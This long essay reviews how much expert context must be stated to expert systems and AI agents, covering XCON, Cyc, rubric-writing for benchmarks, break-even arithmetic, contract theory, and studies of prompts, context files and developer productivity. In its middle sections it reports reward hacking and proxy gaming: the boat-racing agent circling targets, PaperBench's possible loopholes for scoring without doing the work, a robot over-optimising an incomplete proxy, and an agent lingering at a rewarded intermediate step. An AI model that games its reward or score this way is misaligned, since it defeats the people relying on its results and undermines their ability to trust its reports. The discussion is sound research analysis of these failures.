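Polit (1984), writing from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond*, judges that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later trained maintainers through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Because DEC kept releasing new components, a correct rule could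 be wrong a year later. By then the company was writing a successor in a new programming language, designed to make such changes easier.

DEC could afford this because XCON processed so many orders. Middlesex University's course page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and savings of $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text reports DEC's own claim of about $40 million a year in savings, against a cost of "many millions". Both sources are second-hand, and neither explains how DEC calculated the savings, but the program was evidently worth far more than the first person-year spent on it.

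These figures give no sign that adding rules stopped improving the results. The 12 mistakes in 1979 affected at most 12 of the 50 orders, so R1 got at least 76% of them right with 750 rules. By 1986, the program had several times as many rules, and its accuracy had reached the high nineties. Some of the added rules covered machines that did not exist in 1979, so it is hard to say how many rules a given gain in accuracy required.

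It is less clear how far this carries over to other expertise. McDermott called the task "a perfect size". DEC's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together, and he thought R1 would probably never have been adopted at DEC if he had started with those. The experts could also say what was wrong with a bad configuration once they saw it. If the hydrologist can only say "too square", the same method produces rules more slowly or not at all.

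### Cyc and the price of common sense

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that narrow systems like R1 lacked. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He thought Cyc needed a million more assertions like these, and that nobody would find them in books, because stating them to another person would be confusing or even insulting. So his staff entered them by hand, in formal logic.

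The Cyc project therefore tried to write down the context that everybody shares, whereas R1 had needed only what DEC's configurers knew. Lenat did not expect to enter all of it by hand. He predicted that once the hand-written base was large enough, Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025).

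Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary on the PlanetKR mailing list, gives similar figures of more than 2,000 years of work and more than 25 million rules. On Liu's figures, a person-year cost about $100,000 and an assertion only about $7, so the expense came from the number of assertions.

Cyc found paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those that asked for its help. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider trading in which Cyc learned from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. A conventional expert system could have made this sensible inference with one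 extra rule. The company also told the magazine that it interviewed specialists and read the client's documents for each new client, so thirty years of encoding common sense had not removed the need to gather specialist knowledge for each job.

Liu judges Cyc a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023), who develops a rival system for computing with knowledge, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in using logic, much as Aristotle and Leibniz understood it, to describe the world. He admits, though, that he never managed to use Cyc. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does not expect anyone to replace a language model with Cyc, but he thinks machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it. Near the end of his life,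 Lenat argued that joining Cyc to language models would make them more trustworthy and predictable.

Language models have undermined one premise of Cyc. Lenat thought commonsense facts had to be entered by hand because nobody publishes them, yet models trained on published text now answer most questions about them correctly. Marcus wrote in 2023 that AI systems still lacked common sense, which described that year's models better than it describes current ones. Lenat's point about trustworthiness holds up better, since an engineer can trace a conclusion in Cyc back to the assertions that produced it. Cyc has no public test scores to compare with XCON's, so it is impossible to judge whether entering facts by hand was still worthwhile at 30 million assertions.

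### Paying experts to write rubrics

Few people write rules for an inference engine today, but AI companies pay specialists to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to mark an output. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile of one supplier, describes paid experts comparing pairs of answers and explaining which was better. The experts also write rubrics and verifiers, which are procedures that check a result without the expert having to look at it.

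Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, give the fullest account of what a rubric costs. They wanted to test whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and wrote a rubric for each. The rubric is a tree. At the top is a statement that the core contributions have been reproduced, and each branch divides into narrower requirements until an expert could check one in less than 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these final requirements 1 or 0. A branch with parts scored $s_i$ and weighted $w_i$ then gets

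$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the same calculation repeats up to the top.

The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 final requirements. Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it under a formal agreement. Each rubric took many tens of hours of labour over several weeks. Starace and colleagues had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and they found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. Elsewhere they assume a rate of $100 an hour for expert graders. At that rate, a rubric that took 50 hours would cost $5,000 and all 20 would cost $100,000, about as much as one person-year of Cyc.

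The number of criteria is a poor measure of how much expertise went into them. One paper's rubric has 69 final requirements and another's has 1,963, but 1,815 of those 1,963 only check that particular runs took place. The authors' contribution is clearer in the separate addendum for each paper, which contains clarifications that the agent may read. Starace and colleagues had chosen papers that seemed detailed enough to reproduce, but they still needed to ask the authors for clarifications. The builders of the TEA laser also found that published articles were not enough.

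Grading one attempt also took a human expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an automatic judge from a language model. The judge cost about $66 per attempt and agreed with human graders on 83% of the criteria.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, needed many more experts. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and that physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations, about 19 conversations per physician. It also reports that the leading models doubled their average score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. An average score alone would not have shown these weaknesses, and finding them took people who knew which omissions are dangerous.

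The market for such work is now large, though the data on it are poor. In *Mercor*, a profile of a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, Kim (2026) says the laboratories need thousands of specialists and calls this "a fundamental bottleneck", nearly fifty years after Feigenbaum's paper. According to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, the company says it has more than 30,000 experts and pays them an average of $95 an hour.

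*Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that total spending on training data exceeds $10 billion a year. About five companies account for the vast majority, which would be nearly $2 billion each. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a recruitment firm's 2026 guide, gives about half that, roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory. It attributes this figure to *TIME*, via micro1, a company that sells such data. Most of these numbers come from people with an interest in making the market look big, and the two estimates may not count the same things.

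Even so, the scale is larger than anything in the history of expert systems. At $95 an hour, $10 billion would buy about 50,000 person-years of labour, or 25 times what went into Cyc over four decades. The true figure must be lower, because some of the money goes to suppliers' profits and to software, but even 5,000 person-years annually would be more than twice Cyc's total.

### Marking a system that already has defaults

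R1 could run with an incomplete set of rules, but it needed every rule that applied to the order it was processing, because nothing else in the program could make up for a missing one. When no rule in a subtask applied, R1 treated the subtask as finished and went on to the next. A missing rule about a cable could therefore leave the cable out of an order without warning.

An expert can leave out far more when writing for a language model than for an expert system, because the model starts with defaults. In the main PaperBench test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 21.0%. It was given the paper, the addendum and some general instructions, but not the rubric. Nobody had written rules for loading a dataset or training a network, and without rules an expert system would have scored zero. The experts only had to describe what a good result contains, and could leave most of the method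 to the model.

They can also write the criteria in ordinary English, because the judge already has some competence. Starace and colleagues expect that a more reliable judge would need a less detailed rubric, so experts should have to write less as models improve. This fits Ryle's point that a reader must already have some ability to follow any instruction.

The fall won't be even, though, because a better model may need no criterion about training loops but will still need to be told that gauge 4 is faulty. If the rubric for the stream data doesn't mention the gauge, a plot that includes its bad readings can get full marks. With R1, an expert could at least notice that the cable was missing from the diagram. A model's default usually looks like finished work, so the gap is harder to see. Starace and colleagues also say they cannot rule out loopholes that would let an agent earn marks without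 doing the intended work.

Rubrics, like rules, depend on what experts manage to state, so they still rest on the assumption that Stefik and Conway questioned. There is little reason to think that a physician writing criteria omits much less than a surgeon teaching a procedure. Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give a correct method relative to a matching result, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with one rubric author's priorities.

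XCON's rules were also easier to reuse. The same rules configured thousands of different orders, whereas a PaperBench rubric can grade only attempts to replicate one paper. That rubric needs little upkeep because a published paper doesn't change, but physicians will have to revisit HealthBench's criteria as medical advice changes. An AI company can still justify paying for rubrics if training on them improves its model on other tasks for millions of users.

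No company will pay for a rubric about the stream lab's six gauges, and the lab has nobody to share the cost with. Whether the lab should write one depends on how often it would use it. A skill file may suit the lab better. Like XCON's rules, the file would tell the agent what to do and would go out of date when the equipment changed, but the lab could leave out every step the model already gets right.

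## When does it pay to leave context out, and what can go wrong?

A skill file for the stream lab takes time to write, and the lab recovers that time only if it uses the file often enough. Let $T$ be the hours the scientist needs to do a job herself, $S$ the hours she spends once on explaining the job to an agent, and $R$ the hours she spends reviewing and repairing each result. After $n$ jobs of the same kind, delegating has saved her time if

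$$nT > S + nR$$

which, as long as $R$ is smaller than $T$, is the same as $n > S/(T-R)$.

Suppose the job takes her 4 hours, the explanation takes 10, and each review takes 1.5. Each run then saves her 2.5 hours, so she recovers the time spent explaining after four runs. If she needs the job done only once, delegating takes her 11.5 hours instead of 4. One-off research tasks are therefore the worst case, and much research consists of tasks that nobody will repeat in the same form.

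The number of runs she needs to break even is sensitive to $R$. If each review takes 3 hours, she needs ten runs, and at 3.5 hours she needs twenty. At 4 hours or more, she never breaks even. Leaving context out lowers $S$ but may not save time overall. It usually raises $R$, because she has to find and fix whatever the agent guessed wrongly.

She can apply the same reasoning to a single fact. If the fact takes $s$ hours to state, the agent's default is wrong with probability $p$ on each run, and a wrong default takes $r$ hours to repair, stating the fact saves time on average over $n$ runs when $s < npr$. The fault in gauge 4 takes a minute to mention, and she would probably lose an hour by leaving it out, so she should mention it even for a single run. The farm that pumps on Tuesdays also takes a minute to mention, but if it matters in only one run in a thousand and the repair takes an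 hour, she would need about 17 runs to recover that minute.

These sums count only her own hours, so they omit the benefit of an agent that works overnight while she sleeps. They hold only if she could do the job herself and would accept either result. $S$ usually recurs, as DEC found when half of XCON's rules changed every year. Most importantly, $r$ applies only to an error she notices. An error she misses adds nothing to $R$ and may end up in a published paper.

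### Twenty conventions

A model's defaults are often right, which makes it tempting to say little and hope. Suppose a job depends on 20 conventions, such as the units, the time zone and the treatment of duplicate rows, and the model guesses each one correctly with probability 0.9. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

so about seven results in eight contain at least one mistake. Raising the accuracy of each guess to 0.99 gives a fully correct result about 82% of the time. Independence matters here. If the model has picked up the habits of some other branch of hydrology, its mistakes will tend to come together, and then more of the results will be entirely right but the bad ones will be worse.

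On average the model gets only two of the 20 conventions wrong, and the scientist could correct them in two sentences if she knew which two they were. But that depends on what the model would do without being told, which she can't see until it has done it. She knows that her lab keeps the later of two duplicate readings, but she probably doesn't know that most published scripts keep the earlier one, and she may never have thought of it as a choice. The laboratories Collins studied had the same problem of mismatched salience.

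She can catch only some of the wrong conventions by looking at the result. A plot in feet is easy to spot, but a plot made from the earlier duplicates looks just like one made from the later ones. She also can't learn the exceptions once and for all, because a new version of the model may have different defaults. She therefore has to either state all 20 conventions, which takes ten times as many sentences and assumes that she can list them, or check the result closely, which increases $R$.

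### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. In economic theory, the ideal is a complete contingent contract, which would specify what the person doing the work receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts fall well short of this. The paper's example is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

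Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons for such gaps. People fail to think of every circumstance, or decide that further thinking and drafting isn't worth it. They also leave out conditions that a court could not check at reasonable cost, or that they cannot describe without ambiguity. A contract lawyer would have the same difficulty describing the scientist's "too square" peak unambiguously.

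People also leave gaps deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may plan to renegotiate or let a court with better information settle the point. This seems right for preferences the scientist has not yet formed, such as where to put the large flood, since an instruction written beforehand would only commit her to a guess.

Most of these reasons also apply to the reward functions that designers write for AI systems. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards like this one "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

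Contracts work fairly well despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers build AI systems that fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the surrounding culture. Language models have since achieved a good part of this, and few users would need to tell a current model that rotten peas don't count. But a model can still miss the customs of a particular lab. If the agent fills a gap differently than the scientist intended, she has no court to turn to, so she has to settle the matter herself and deal with the consequences of the mistake.

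### Rules in advance or judgement afterwards

A legislature can set a speed limit, or it can require people to drive with reasonable care and let a court decide later who did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, such as the speed limit, from standards, such as reasonable care, by whether they get their content before or after people act.

Under either a rule or a standard, somebody has to work out what the law should require. With a rule, the legislature does this once for every case the rule covers. With a standard, drivers have to predict what a court will decide, and the court has to decide each dispute as it arises. Rules are therefore more efficient when similar cases keep coming up, while standards are better for rare or varied cases, since most of the effort of writing rules for them would go into cases that never happen.

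The stream lab faces the same choice. Units and time zones matter every month, so the lab should state them in its instructions. A reading above five metres might occur once in ten years, so the lab can instead write "show me anything above five metres before you delete it". Stating the units and time zones adds to $S$, while asking to see high readings adds to $R$ only in a month that has one.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates this question from how detailed a command is. People often confuse the two when they complain about rules. "Delete any reading above five metres" would delete accurate readings in a record flood, but this may only mean that the rule is too simple. A command that also kept high readings when the next gauge upstream had risen would still be a rule, and it would preserve the flood data.

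A lab can also start with a standard and turn it into rules. It could give the agent a short request, correct the first result, and add the corrections to the skill file. Courts do something like this when they follow earlier decisions. The lab then writes instructions only for points that have come up, which is sensible when it doesn't know the exceptions in advance. However, the skill file will cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The lab must also be able to tolerate mistakes in the early runs, so an instruction not to overwrite the original data belongs in the first message.

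### When the agent pursues only what she mentioned

In these examples, an omission takes a few hours to repair. It can do far more damage if the agent optimizes hard for whatever the scientist did mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. She gives a robot a proxy, a score that depends on only some of these attributes. The robot then raises the proxy as far as limited resources allow.

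Suppose the agent has ten hours of computing time. It spends $x$ hours polishing the figure and $y$ hours checking the readings, so $x + y = 10$. The result is worth $\ln x + \ln y$ to the scientist, so each extra hour on either task helps less than the one before, and neglecting either task completely is a disaster. She asks only for a good figure. The agent starts with one hour on the figure and keeps moving time from the readings to the figure.

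| Hours on the figure ($x$) | Hours on checking ($y$) | Value to the scientist ($\ln x + \ln y$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

At first the agent does what she would have wanted. After five hours, each further improvement to the figure does her more harm than good, and after nine she is worse off than she was with the starting arrangement. The value has no lower limit, because $\ln y$ falls towards minus infinity as $y$ approaches zero. Someone watching only the quality of the figure would see steady improvement.

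Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Their main condition is that, for any level of value $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ to the person form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. If this holds, and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, then fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings the value to her below $u$, however low $u$ is. This is true whichever attributes she mentioned and whatever method the robot uses.

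Both conditions matter. If the result were worth $x + y$ to the scientist, every split of hours between the figure and checking would be worth ten, so her omission would do no harm. The theorem does not apply in this case because the set of acceptable states is unbounded. If the lab's software instead always spent at least two hours on checks, the worst the agent could do would be $\ln 8 + \ln 2 \approx 2.77$, which is still better than where it started. One sentence that sets a minimum can therefore substitute for much of a full statement of her preferences, although she still has to know what to set a minimum for.

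The paper also analyses two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain for the person. If the agent had started with one hour on the figure, five on checking and four unused, it could have put the spare hours into the figure and reached the best possible split. If all ten hours had been in use, it could not have added any time to the figure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

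The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails in the worst case, because a robot might give up a huge amount of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in something mentioned, and then the only safe course is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can name the attributes that matter most to her at the moment, let it work briefly, and name new ones. In the example, she would ask for a better figure until $x$ reached five and then stop. The robot must also change things slowly enough for her to keep up. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies, the process converges on the best outcome the person could have had.

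The remedy lets her give the robot a short list of attributes at each step, but to choose what matters most at the moment, she has to compare all the attributes, including those she never thought to mention. She therefore still needs the full list in her head, and someone who doesn't know which of her 20 conventions are exceptions doesn't have that list.

The theorem fits present language models only loosely. The robot in the model has no information about what the person wants except the proxy, whereas a language model has defaults and will often do some checking that nobody asked for. The theorem also describes optimisation run to its limit, and an agent that writes one script and stops may never get past the first few rows of the table. The assumptions fit training better, because developers adjust a model over many steps to raise a fixed reward or rubric score, but developers also stop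 training and change the score when they see something going wrong. The theorem is a good reason to worry more as an agent works longer and harder on a fixed, incomplete target, but it can't be used to predict how bad a particular result will be.

Mentioning everything wouldn't be enough either if the weights were wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for an intermediate step. Suppose finishing a job earns 100 points, after which the agent can earn nothing for a thousand steps, while the proxy gives 5 points a step for staying at the intermediate stage. An agent that finishes the job averages about 0.1 points a step, while one that stays at the intermediate stage averages 5. Similarly, if a lab gave its agent a little credit for every cleaned file, the agent might keep cleaning files and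 never do the analysis. The example depends on the goal being rewarded rarely, so it doesn't show that every small error in a reward is serious. But such errors are easy to make, because people do want the intermediate steps done.

### How much would they need to tell each other?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much communication people and AI systems need to agree on what is good. In the model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, have $M$ objectives, each scoring states of the world between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and exchange messages. They have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$, allowing a small chance of failure.

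Nayebi proves that there are cases in which any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Twice as many objectives need twice as many bits, and going from two agents to six multiplies the number by nine. Precision is cheap by comparison, since tightening $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. For one broad class of methods, the bound also grows with the number of states that an objective can depend on. That number gets large quickly, as 20 yes-or-no facts about a dataset already allow about a million combinations.

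Agents with limited computing power can also miss rare events. If they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they will usually need about a million samples to find a state that comes up once in a million draws. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its score, is inevitable somewhere in a large space of states, and recommends agreeing on fewer objectives, revealing them gradually, and concentrating checks on the states where a mistake would be dangerous.

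That is reasonable advice, but the bounds are weaker than the phrase "intrinsic barriers" suggests. The proof shows that hard cases exist, but not that ordinary preferences are among them. Work that grows in proportion to the number of objectives is manageable when there are 20 of them. It becomes unmanageable only if people need something like a separate objective for every state of the world. Nayebi gives an example in which two agents with one objective would need vastly more computing steps than there are atoms in the universe. But this figure is an upper bound for one method, which requires the agents to pass for ideal reasoners. A simpler method might need far fewer steps.

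The bounds also count bits, but the scientist is short of time, which she spends working out which questions need an answer. One yes-or-no answer for each of her 20 conventions comes to 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. The model's training text already supplies many of the bits that a colleague from another field would need, so she doesn't have to state them. Nayebi's agents don't have to work out which questions to answer, because they all know the objectives from the start.

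### Programmers who thought they were saving time

Few people have measured whether delegation is worthwhile for experts who know their work well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known attempt, a randomised trial run from February to June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they already knew, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, the trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and the developers had on average five years' experience with their projects. They mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

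Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%. So people can be wrong even about the sign of $T - R$, and feeling that they saved time is poor evidence that they did.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, including project size, quality standards, and the developers' experience with AI tools. One suggested cause is unstated context. Someone who has maintained a project for five years knows the reasons for the odd parts of the code, and can often fix a problem faster than she can explain it. In the formula, her $T$ is small because she already has the context, and her $S$ is comparatively large because the tool has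 none of it. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not vary how much context the tools received, so it does not show how much of the 19% slowdown came from unstated context.

The figure describes tools from early 2025, and METR's later results point in the opposite direction. In August 2025, METR began a second study, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these raw estimates.

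| Study | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but treats these numbers as very weak evidence of how much. The main reason is that people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. These problems left out the tasks and developers with the most to gain, so the true speedup is likely to be larger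 than the estimates. Other problems are harder to correct for. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and some who ran an agent in the background while doing other work struggled to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions to favour a high figure and does not offer 20% as a best guess. Even so, the gain is much smaller than some developers report for themselves.

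In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial explains that neat, well-defined tasks seemed to suit the study. The participant didn't submit large, open-ended tasks because they were harder to spell out, although AI might have helped more with those. If others did the same, the trial mostly left out the tasks with the largest $S$. It may therefore provide little evidence about the work for which a scientist would most like to know whether delegation is worthwhile.

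The results for the new developers in the second study also fit the context explanation rather badly, though they hardly count as evidence against it. METR recruited these developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where one might expect less unstated history and so a bigger gain from AI. Their estimated gain was instead smaller than the original developers'. However, the confidence intervals overlap a great deal, and the selection problems affect both groups.

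Both trials timed only the person doing the task. In a team, some of $R$ falls on whoever reviews the work or fixes it later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, describes data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per accepted change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The figures need some caution because they come from a vendor, and teams that adopted AI may also have changed in other ways. Still, the data suggest that a developer can break even on her own time while her team does not.

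## How far do written instructions and follow-up questions close the gap?

Whether one more fact is worth stating depends on how often a model's default is wrong and how reliably the model uses the fact when given it. A scientist can rarely estimate either number for her own work. Since 2025, several groups have measured something close to them by adding information to prompts or removing it, and counting how often the model succeeds. Extra text raised success rates a great deal in some of these experiments, and in others it changed little except the cost. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the text contained something the model would otherwise have got wrong.

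### Guessing what a prompt leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* gives the most detailed figures on how models handle unstated requirements. It tested 60 requirements across three tasks, which were explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. In the main experiment, each prompt stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements, and automatic checkers scored the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini on all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of their outputs. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6%.

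The models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under particular conditions, such as a reminder about visas for a trip abroad. Much of what the stream lab leaves unsaid is conditional (gauge 4 is unreliable, but only after March), so the lower figure probably applies better to the lab. Even that may be too high, because the researchers picked requirements that many developers would plausibly share, and no model could guess something as specific to the lab as a student having knocked gauge 4.

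Developers also seem to be poor judges of what to include in a prompt. Models met 65.2% of the requirements the researchers took from existing prompts without being told. Compliance with unstated requirements was also less stable when models were updated. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of them, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

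Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested shorter prompts in a side experiment in *GDPval*, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with 14 years' experience on average. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. For the side experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The researchers describe giving the short prompts only to GPT-5, so the test doesn't show how much worse a human professional would have done with them.

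The result affects how to read GDPval's main scores. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that round, matched or beat the human professional on 47.6% of the 220 tasks used for grading. But those tasks came with full prompts, 89% of which the graders considered well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, and they acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to find out what the task is. The scores therefore measure what a model can do after someone has spent the hours that the last section called $S$.

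Stronger models guess more of the requirements that people leave unstated. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of them, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. Later models probably guess even more, though mainly where many people would want the same thing.

### The same facts, one message at a time

People often supply missing context over several messages, as they notice the gaps. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested how well this works. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries and school mathematics, and broke each into pieces. A separate model played the user and released at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later says how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. The researchers tested 15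 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their scores fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving it all at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that first attempt after the missing facts arrived.

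Repeating the facts within the same conversation helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the facts spread across messages. A final message restating everything raised the score to 76.6, while giving the same list at the start of a new conversation raised it to 90.9. A scientist who remembers gauge 4 in her fifth message might therefore do better to start a new conversation with a complete request.

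The simulated conversations were unrealistic in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The simulated user gave out only one fact at a time, even when the model could have used all of them, and most real users would share more at once. But the simulated user also had every missing fact and was willing to reveal it, while real people are often less prepared. The researchers think that, on balance, their figures understate the problem.

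Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap has narrowed for some systems but has not closed. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) made the same comparison with models that first search a collection of documents for evidence. These systems were still less accurate and less reliable when the question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored answers to real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first answer to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence, because a patient's third question may be harder than the first. The exception in the first study is more informative because it shows that a model can take in facts over several messages without losing much, though users would still have to test whether their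 own model can.

### Context files that agents follow without doing better

A team can write down its standing context once instead of repeating it. Software projects often do this in a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start work. More than 60,000 public projects had one by early 2026, and the companies that make the agents recommend the practice.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help coding agents. They gave four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, real bugs to fix and features to add. 300 of the tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set from popular projects that had no context files. The other 138 came from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written them. The agents worked with no context file, with a model-generated one or, for the 138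 tasks, with the one the developers had written.

| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 from less familiar projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 from less familiar projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The increase in cost was clearer, at least for the generated files. That increase may not occur everywhere, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which context files made Codex agents more efficient.

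The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but this did not help agents reach the relevant code any sooner, apparently because they could navigate the project without one.

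The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting some of the benefits a team might want. Many of the original bug reports were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each as a detailed description with a specification. The rewrites probably supplied some of the context that a developer's file would otherwise have provided. The new tests were also designed to accept any working solution, so an agent got no credit for following the team's preferred style. Gloaguen and colleagues agree that the files are useful for stating unusual conventions. Their results are evidence against long overviews and generated files, but provide little evidence about whether a short list of things an outsider would get wrong is useful.

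### Why more text can make things worse

Adding requirements to a prompt can also reduce compliance with the others. *What Prompts Don't Say* tested prompts with one to 19 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one. With 19 in the prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance also fell where there was no obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples.

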